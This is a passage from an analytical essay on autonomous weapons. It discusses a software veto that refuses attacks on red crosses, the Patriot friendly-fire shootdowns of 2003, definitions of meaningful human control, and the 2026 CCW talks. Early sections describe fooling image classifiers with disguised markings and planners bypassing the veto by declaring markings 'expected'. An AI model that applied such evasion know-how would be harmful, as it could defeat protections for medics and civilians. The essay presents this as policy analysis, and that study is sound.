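Galliott and Scholz reply that perfidy is already illegal and that a false red cross is easy to spot. Surveillance aircraft can look for new markings, and armed forces can check them with the Red Cross. Planners can then declare the marking expected, and the software will no longer refuse the attack. This is a good answer for the second missile but not for the first, whose software must accept or refuse the target within two seconds. The procedure also lets planners bypass the veto by declaring a real ambulance's markings expected. Arkin's rule that two people must approve, with notice to lawyers, would be a sensible safeguard.

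An enemy could also deceive the software without people noticing. In one experiment discussed by Galliott and Scholz, researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed limit sign every time. Similar marks might prevent a missile from recognising a real red cross, or make it detect one where a human would see none. The researchers had cropped the images by hand, and a second team found that software which first locates the sign in the whole image still recognised it every time. This weakens the original result but does not show that such software would withstand other attacks, and Galliott and Scholz call for more research.

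They also want to publish the software and its training images so that researchers everywhere can find its weaknesses and poorer countries can use it. But an enemy could use the same files to test false markings before painting them on a vehicle.

An electronic emblem would be harder to forge than a painted one. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes protective signals on several frequencies, so that a drone or missile need not rely on seeing a coloured mark. *A next generation protective emblem* adds encryption and authentication, which would let a weapon check that a signal is genuine. An enemy could still steal a transmitter. A medic's transmitter can also break, so a missing signal must never count as evidence that a vehicle is a lawful target.

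### False refusals, command and careless operators

A false refusal is most dangerous when soldiers need immediate help. Devitt and colleagues expect such errors to be infrequent, but they have no error rates to support this. An armed force could limit the veto to planned strikes, where a delay usually does less harm, but the veto would then be missing from the kind of attack in which it was most needed. Most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen were responses to targets that appeared at short notice, and the American strike on the hospital in Afghanistan was meant to defend troops on the ground.

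Commanders may also object that they cannot rely on weapons that disobey. Arkin and colleagues reply that soldiers must obey only lawful orders, and that a robot likewise has a responsibility to refuse unethical ones. An advantage of a machine is that the commander can read its rules beforehand. Even so, its vetoes are harder to predict in practice, because the commander cannot know which shadow or stain the software will mistake for a red cross.

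The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made the source of such rules a sensitive matter. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then signed a deal with OpenAI that allows "any lawful use". MinAI fits that standard better than a supplier's ban on whole categories of use, because its list is meant to cover only attacks the law already forbids. The armed forces would still have to accept that the software will sometimes refuse an attack they consider lawful.

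Another objection is that operators will check less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Devitt and colleagues describe the software as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a human would do, but this is true only if the human keeps checking as carefully as before. Suppose an operator wrongly approves attacks on 1 percent of the protected vehicles that appear as possible targets. Software that catches 80 percent of these mistakes reduces the figure to 0.2 percent. If the operator becomes careless and approves 5 percent, the software reduces the figure only to 1 percent, the same as for a careful operator without the software.

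Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns of a similar problem with software that recommends targets, because people tend to trust its output too much. MinAI logs every refusal for review, which is a partial remedy. If commanders investigated correct refusals as near misses by the operator, operators would be less tempted to rely on the software.

### Law that needs judgement

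Applying the law of war takes more than recognising a red cross. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack, and a strike on a military target can still be illegal if it would kill too many civilians nearby. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that engineers can build weapons designed to avoid civilians, but that experts say machines should never decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

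MinAI largely avoids this problem because it does not decide whether an attack is lawful. When it does not refuse an attack, that means only that the software found nothing on its list, and someone still has to weigh the expected civilian deaths. In a broader reply, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that critics misunderstand the principle when they conclude that weapons violate it if they cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Wood states the principle as a requirement that combatants not make civilians the object of attack. On that reading, software that can veto an attack can help people meet their duty even if it does not understand the law.

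The objection is stronger for surrender than for symbols. Hehir argues that algorithms detect patterns without context and cannot recognise surrender. Her claim is too broad, because the trials with raised hands and white flags show that software can recognise some common gestures. But a frightened soldier may surrender in a way that the training images did not include, and a fighter may raise both arms to signal to someone else. The veto can still save some of those who surrender, as long as operators don't assume that nobody has surrendered whenever the software allows an attack.

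### Proposals and tests since 2025

Recent research has proposed stricter rules for when a weapon may act, though mostly in theory or simulation. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses an invented scenario in which an autonomous weapon may attack only if it can distinguish targets from everything else with high confidence. A MinAI missile, by contrast, continues its attack when it cannot clearly identify what it is about to hit. The stricter rule would protect more civilians but also stop more lawful attacks.

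*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) applies written rules to a language model that coordinates equipment at a military checkpoint. The operator's instructions cannot override the safety rules or the rules of engagement, and the system must switch to defensive monitoring if a person's intent is unclear. The framework leaves out the operator override that Arkin's team had doubts about. Such a rule is safest when it only blocks force, because the operator cannot correct the system if it wrongly identifies someone as hostile.

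*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would put legal rules on a chip in the vehicle, and the chip would check each manoeuvre before allowing it. Its worked example is a fictional search and rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

In February 2026, during the war with Iran, an American strike mistakenly hit an Iranian elementary school. It killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media cited by Lyngaas. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault, but Hehir writes that most of the blame has fallen on human error. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026). ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that military AI and other new technologies often increase the risks to civilians.

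A missile that looked only for red crosses would probably not have spared the school, but one that stored the school's location might have, provided that its map did not come from the same faulty intelligence used to choose the target. Devitt and colleagues describe a possible independent source called Whiteflag, an open protocol that lets hospitals, aid groups and others send their positions directly to armed forces and keeps a permanent record of each message. In tests, it had reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning that it worked but still needed trials in realistic operations.

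## What counts as meaningful human control

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that can detect, classify and engage a target largely by itself. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Soldiers had the power to block both attacks, so anyone who defines meaningful human control has to explain what more was needed.

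### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system on and off for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

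The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait with a pilot and a navigator in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The soldiers had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and the missile killed both men instantly at nearly 18,000 feet. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human approved the shot, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

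The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found failures on both sides. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

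The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked alone, not that it fired automatically. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

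Commanders responded by ordering launchers to standby, so that no battery could fire until someone returned its launchers to "ready". On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. Its missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

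| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What Patriot reported | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Mode | Semi-automatic | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Human action before the launch | Approved the engagement | Ordered launchers to ready |
| How a human could have blocked the attack | Withhold approval or abort the missile | Leave launchers on standby or abort the missile |
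| Deaths | 2 | 1 |

Accounts of the F/A-18 case conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusions of Central Command, the American headquarters for the war. In that version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered two launches. Hawley believes that radar interference created a false track, and that the interceptor, with no missile there to hit, locked on to the nearby F/A-18. His account explains more, because Central Command's summary left out how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. But he had earlier described the case himself as a misclassification of the aircraft.

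Central Command also found that the matching reports had made the operators increasingly confident. They should have been less confident, because interference or the same software error could have affected both batteries, in which case the second report added little to the first.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success, because batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and none did any damage. But it found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared far less information than people assumed. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, did not fit a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

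There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### Why the operators' veto failed

A veto is nominal if the operator may block an attack but has no realistic chance of recognising that the attack is wrong. It is effective if the operator has the information, time and readiness to use it. The Tornado battery's veto was close to nominal, because almost everything the soldiers knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

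Suppose Patriot wrongly labels ten friendly aircraft as missiles. Soldiers with the formal power to reject the labels might reject nine of them if they can ask an air traffic controller about each aircraft, leaving one in danger. Soldiers who have the same power but see only the labels have no reason to reject any, so all ten aircraft are in danger.

Training had made matters worse. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes a study he and colleagues did for the Army after the shootdowns. Crews had drilled routines until they could perform them quickly, but had little practice in judging doubtful cases. The Army's own inquiry criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley and his colleagues warned against blaming the operators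 too much, since they had done what the Army taught them. In his later paper, Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that even experienced operators probably would not have done much better, because they too would have had little time and information. This seems too pessimistic about the Tornado. The British finding suggests that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, although soldiers who believe a missile is coming at them need a very good reason to wait.

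In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to pass the warning on, but he reported a malfunction because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was right. According to CNAS, Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he could judge the warning using knowledge of nuclear strategy that did not come from the machine.

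### Definitions from 2013 to 2016

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm from weapons. It used the term in a 2013 report on British policy, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack and set three conditions. First, the people planning and carrying out the attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

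*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) bases its definition on how armed forces already use weapons. Under this definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the situation. Engineers must also design and test the weapon, and the armed forces must train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

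The main change is the addition of design, testing and training, and the Tornado case shows why it matters. The soldiers made a conscious decision that was arguably lawful given what they knew. An American investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed their procedures and not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A reviewer who looked only at the decision might conclude that the humans had been in control. The broad missile criteria and the training in quick reactions are much clearer failures, and both dated from long before that night.

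Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, call for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability. Horowitz and Scharre do not list the power to stop an attack after it begins as a separate condition. The intervention condition would rule out some weapons that Horowitz and Scharre's conditions might allow, such as a well-tested missile that nobody can recall after launch.

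Even people who worked out these conditions did not necessarily want them in a treaty. In a statement to diplomats that April, CNAS (2015) left open whether the concept was useful or necessary.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to press a button. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process in them that they own and that responds to reasons. A man who would have stopped if he had seen a child in the road acts from such a process, but a man having a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from individuals to people and machines working together, and set two conditions.

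The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the humans in it, to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but does not respond to humidity. One can test a weapon for tracking by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the weapon's behaviour changes. If the attack continues after a target surrenders, the weapon is not tracking a reason that matters.

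The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. This understanding puts that person in a position to answer for the system. A supervisor who does not know the traffic rules cannot fill this role for a driverless car.

Patriot failed the tracking condition in both shootdowns. Its users wanted it to destroy enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but it responded to a flight profile that a friendly aircraft could share, or to interference. Tracing is harder to judge, because some engineers and testers knew about the misclassification problem. But nobody with that knowledge seems to have been able to act on it when the soldiers fired, and the officer who ordered the launchers brought to ready did not understand what his order would do.

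### Turning the two conditions into a design

These conditions are too abstract for engineers to build from directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a design should have. They developed the properties through discussion among engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, and illustrate them with driverless cars and software that screens job applicants. They have not shown by experiment that the properties prevent accidents, but each one corresponds to a specific fault in Patriot.

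Designers should define the situations in which the system may operate, including both moral and technical limits. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. According to Hawley, Patriot works in lower and far more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to misidentify a target. The Army first advised against using the automatic mode, then came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War without making sure it suited skies full of friendly aircraft.

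Humans and machines should also have compatible models of the situation and of each other. The officer at Karbala took "ready" to mean prepared to fire, but in automatic mode the order gave the battery permission to fire. A display warning him that the order would launch a missile might have saved the F/A-18.

People should bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at Karbala for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this an unfair judgment made in hindsight, and The Washington Post reports that Central Command decided against any punishment. A reprimand would have put most of the blame on the person who had the least time to act and knew the least about the system's design.

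The last property is an explicit link between each action of the machine and people who know they are morally responsible for it. For the Tornado, that would mean identifying the people who approved the missile criteria and making sure they knew at the time that a friendly crew might die if the criteria were too broad.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, start from the team instead of the machine. Humans should make every moral decision, by which they mean any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy, and machines should make none. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a human has already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship its crew chose.

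When humans describe the target more loosely, it is harder to tell whether the machine is carrying out a decision or making one. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the examples of a mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They admit that there is no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. Patriot in automatic mode is close to the unmanned vessel, because humans decided to shoot at missiles but left the system to classify what was a missile.

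They also warn against giving humans moral tasks they cannot perform. If a driverless car suddenly hands control to its passenger in a difficult situation, the passenger takes the blame for a fault in the design. The researchers call this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The soldiers in the Tornado case were in a similar position.

### A takeover by Auto GCAS under both conditions

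Auto GCAS does well on tracking. The relevant reasons are mainly the pilot's wish to live and need to fly low without interference. The software takes over when a crash is imminent but leaves the controls alone while the pilot still has time to pull up. A pilot with an unusual reason to keep diving, such as steering a burning aircraft away from houses, can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick. Tracking is still incomplete, because the software does nothing when its navigation data fail, even though the pilot has just as much reason to be rescued.

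Tracing is also easy to show. The engineers measured when pilots would consider a takeover premature, tested the recovery more than a thousand times and set its priorities deliberately. Commanders chose to install the system, and pilots now learn about it in training.

However, the tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding, so the engineers alone would satisfy it. Auto GCAS would have met the condition even in the first year of the Air Force's field study, when squadron pilots knew little about it. This is too lenient for any system that can override an alert operator. The 737 MAX crews faced software that Boeing had not told them existed, and what its engineers knew did not help them in the cockpit.

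On this theory, an operator's power to intervene is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The trainee whom Auto GCAS rescued in 2016 was unconscious and controlled nothing when the recovery began. The system still met both conditions, because it responded to what he would have wanted, and other people understood it and could answer for it. Patriot's operators could have blocked the launch that killed the Tornado crew, but the system did not track the reasons that mattered.

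People who define control as the power to intervene reject that conclusion. Liu and Xu write that a design undermines the core of meaningful human control if it stops human decisions from taking effect, for example by letting algorithms overrule human adjustments. During a recovery, Auto GCAS blocks the pilot's roll and yaw commands, and an unconscious pilot cannot reach the cancel switch. On this view, the trainee lost control of his aircraft for several seconds. The takeover was still right because it saved his life, even though he did not control it.

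The disagreement is mostly about words for a rescue system, since both sides can approve of the takeover, but it has practical consequences for weapons. Even if nobody could stop a weapon after launch, it might respond well to its commander's reasons, and its designers might understand it thoroughly. It could therefore meet the tracking and tracing conditions but fail any definition that requires the power to intervene.

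A defender of tracking can reply that such a weapon is under meaningful human control only if it responds to every reason that matters, including new ones. If an ambulance drives up and the weapon attacks anyway, it was never under that control. This is correct in theory, but people may not discover that the weapon ignores a reason until it has killed the ambulance crew. The reasons for not flying into the ground are few and hardly change, so engineers can build nearly all of them into the software. But there are too many reasons for calling off an attack to list in advance, and some depend on recognising what people intend. A human who can intervene can supply a reason the designers forgot, so the ability to intervene matters more in an attack than in a pull-up.

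### Whether the standard is too vague

Most participants in the debate accept that humans should stay responsible for the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that participants agree on nothing beyond this, and that even supporters of meaningful human control dispute what makes control meaningful. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and is not part of the law of war. They add that the United States criticises it as subjective and ambiguous.

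Supporters can reply that law often relies on broad terms such as "reasonable care", which courts have given a usable meaning case by case. A strict definition written in 2013 might already be out of date. Some authors have also proposed narrower tests. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes assessing a weapon by time, geography and discernment.

Patriot's history supports the critics on this point. Hawley writes that air defence systems had been required to have "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how engineers designed the systems or how soldiers used them. Officials could say they met it as long as someone was sitting at the console. Unlike a court, an air defence battery does not produce a steady series of public cases from which a meaning could develop.

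An armed force could make the standard more precise by measuring whether a veto is effective. Instructors could insert false targets into exercises without warning and count how often the operators reject them. Suppose operators reject 18 of 20 false targets when they have a minute and a radio link to air controllers, but only two of 20 when they have ten seconds and no link. The armed force would then know when its human in the loop is a safeguard. Instructors would also have to compare these results with how often the same operators reject real targets, because a crew that never fires would reject every false target too.

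After 2003 the Army moved in this direction by adding incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and teaching soldiers to question the system's classifications. But Hawley notes that it did not make the training much longer.

### Control spread across planning and command

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, argues that the debate focuses too much on the operator and the weapon. By the time a pilot releases a bomb, other people may have selected the target, estimated the danger to civilians, checked the law and chosen the munition. The pilot may know little about the target and still be part of a careful process. Van Diggelen and colleagues make a similar point, citing an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the strike.

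The Tornado case supports this view. The British inquiry traced the loss to people who wrote the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. It also found that the planners of the Tornado's return route had not considered Patriot's positions and fields of fire. The soldiers who fired had one minute to decide, but any of these other people could have prevented the deaths without being near the battery.

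Dividing control among several people can also leave nobody responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The inquiry listed numerous contributory factors, and the American investigation led to no charges or discipline. Each person who shares control needs a defined part of it, so that one person must answer for the missile criteria and another for the flight routes.

Early decisions also go out of date. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think, but they cannot know exactly what the situation will be. Real-time control lets them use current information but may leave them too little time. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. In the Tornado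 case, planners could have narrowed the missile criteria before the war, and the soldiers could then have used their minute to check the few tracks that remained doubtful.

### When events move too fast for a human

Some attacks leave no time for human approval. Hawley accepts that defence against ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for an operator to take part in every step. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the decision harmed no one.

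The speed argument is a good one against requiring human approval for every interception, but it does not rule out human control. Commanders can still decide in advance where and when the automatic mode may operate and which kinds of target it may engage. They can also switch it off after a mistake. The argument is weakest when defenders of automation extend it from ballistic missiles to aircraft, which usually leave more time to decide.

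Giving operators more time is not enough either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes had about four minutes between detecting an Iranian airliner and deciding to shoot it down. Several of them wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. *Machine Failing* discusses two possible explanations. The ship's combat system, Aegis, may have given the airliner's track number to another aircraft without alerting the crew, or crew members may have mistaken its falling distance for a falling altitude. In either case, a clearer display would have helped more than extra time.

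A 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, in which nobody died, revived the issue. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over weapons that could kill without human input. That connection is premature until investigators establish what the operators saw and whether automation misled them, because friendly fire also happens without automation.

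### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that certification matters more than control by an operator. People under stress make errors, so keeping a human in the loop can make an attack less accurate. Before armed forces use an autonomous weapon, she would require them to prove through rigorous testing that it performs better than people.

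The Patriot case partly supports her, because the operators approved the machine's error instead of correcting it. Hawley, after a career of trying to improve such supervision, calls it in many respects unreasonable to expect of people. *Machine Failing* adds that many important safety decisions come early. It cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 percent of safety decisions came while engineers were still developing the concept.

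But testing helps only if someone acts on the results. Before the war, tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors work through a fixed sequence of stages, and soldiers first use the product near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Whoever certifies a system at the end of that process could come under heavy pressure to approve it.

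Users may also operate a weapon in ways that its testers never tried. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software had grown the longer the computer ran without a restart, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long.

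CNAS makes the strongest case for keeping a human who can intervene. A thousand copies of a program may all make the same mistake at once, which different people rarely do. After each Patriot shootdown, humans were able to stop the system. CNAS argues that a fully autonomous version might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until someone stopped it or it ran out of missiles. Testing makes a first error less likely, and a person who can switch the system off limits how many more follow. Horowitz and Scharre include testing in their definition of meaningful human control, so certification need not be an alternative to it.

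### Raising the supervisor's capacity

If machines are too fast or too numerous for one supervisor, designers can limit the machines or try to help the supervisor keep up. Liu and Xu favour stricter limits as the risk rises. In their scheme, AI may decide routine matters on its own and make proposals when the risk is moderate, but humans must make the final decision on autonomous weapons. They also want displays that suit the way people think. Their scheme does not solve Patriot's problem, because a soldier who approves a false missile report has also made the final decision.

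A more ambitious proposal is to connect the supervisor's brain to the machine. A brain-computer interface reads brain signals and turns them into commands, and some designs also send information back to the brain. In 2019 DARPA funded six teams to develop interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling several drones. Supporters hope faster communication will let one person supervise more machines and intervene sooner.

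The interface would help most when a supervisor understands the problem but cannot enter a command quickly enough. In 2003, the soldiers could press the controls in time but did not know that the object labelled a missile was a Tornado. A faster link to the same false label would only have let them approve it sooner. An interface could help if it brought in independent information, but so could a radio link to the air controllers, which the soldiers' battery lacked.

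The signals are also unreliable, because scalp electrodes pick up muscle noise, as they do in a fighter cockpit. If the system misreads a passing thought as approval, or reacts to a flash of recognition before the soldier has had time to think, the soldier will be on record as approving an attack that nobody decided to make. For tracing, this could be worse than having no human in the loop, because the soldier would seem responsible for the machine's error.

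Some of these problems would be smaller if the interface could only stop attacks, as MinAI does, although wrongly cancelling an attack could let a real missile through. The supervisor would still need a reason to stop the attack, and the interface cannot provide one if all its information comes from the weapon.

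## What states have agreed on human control of weapons

No treaty defines meaningful human control over weapons. In September 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a non-binding text that requires human judgement and control over autonomous weapons. In November, they gave themselves two years to develop it into an international instrument, but did not decide whether that instrument would be binding.

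### The Convention and its expert group

The 1980 Convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Supporters of a treaty want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The law of war already applies to these weapons, and the protocol would add specific bans and limits.

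The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This slows progress but keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. The Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, who presided over the November conference, pointed out in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the members include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. States could make a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, but it would bind only those that joined.

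After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 they asked it to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He stopped the clock on the last evening, so the report's official date of adoption is 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

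### How the elements define an autonomous weapon

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Shortly before adoption, In den Bosch explained how the group understood the final definition, in paragraph 25. His explanation is recorded in a United Nations machine transcript, which is not an official record.

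The definition depends on what a system can do. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A state therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by giving its autonomous mode a harmless name. On this reading, Patriot is an autonomous weapon even when its crew runs it in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire automatically.

The definition excludes a system that attacks a specific group of targets determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category, such as a type of vehicle, and the system determines which objects belong to it, the system is autonomous. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes a very similar distinction, and both have the same weakness, which is that a formation can scatter before the weapon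 arrives.

### What the elements require of humans

In den Bosch summarised the adopted elements for the committee preparing the November conference, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement for human judgement and control, to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. They also include measures on reducing risks throughout a weapon's life and on responsibility and accountability.

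He did not describe this control as "meaningful". Campaigners had noticed the trend away from that word, and held an event during the September session on "the retreat from 'meaningful'". Pairing control with judgement looks like a compromise, because the United States has long preferred the term "judgement". During the debate on paragraph 36, which contains the requirement, one delegation argued for keeping "human control" because identifying civilians and weighing harm to them requires human reasoning. According to another United Nations transcript, it added that states also need the concept to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.

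The group dropped several stricter provisions in the last days of the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) describes a draft that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these terms is in the adopted text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group also removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. That leaves out human rights law, which limits the force police may use.

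Instead of predictability, the text now requires that it be possible to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that he had changed this wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The difference between possible and actual understanding would have mattered in Iraq in 2003, when the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready could have understood that this would fire a missile but did not.

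Limits on targets also became weaker. Earlier drafts allowed autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. The Red Cross wanted this limit back because other objects can stop being lawful targets. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Neither provision appears in the summaries of the adopted text, and in November the Red Cross was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

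It is less clear whether the adopted elements limit the duration and area of a weapon's operation. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit how long, where and on what scale such a weapon operates. In den Bosch said on 3 September that one of the provisions on human control essentially followed the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. He may have meant these limits, but his summary of the adopted elements does not mention them. It also does not mention a duty to keep a human able to stop an attack or deactivate the weapon.

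Türkiye's statement just before adoption suggests that some states would resist such a duty. Türkiye said it understood that the references to control and human judgement did not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct human control. It added that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out functions that a weapon performs by itself within limits a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". No other delegation spoke against this, but their silence in a late meeting is weak evidence that they agreed.

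### Three systems under the definition

No official source applies the definition to an aircraft that takes control to avoid hitting the ground, a weapon that refuses an attack or a fighter whose pilot has passed out. The classifications in this table are therefore an interpretation of In den Bosch's explanation, and states may disagree with them.

| What the system does | Who selects the target | Autonomous weapon? |
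|---|---|---|
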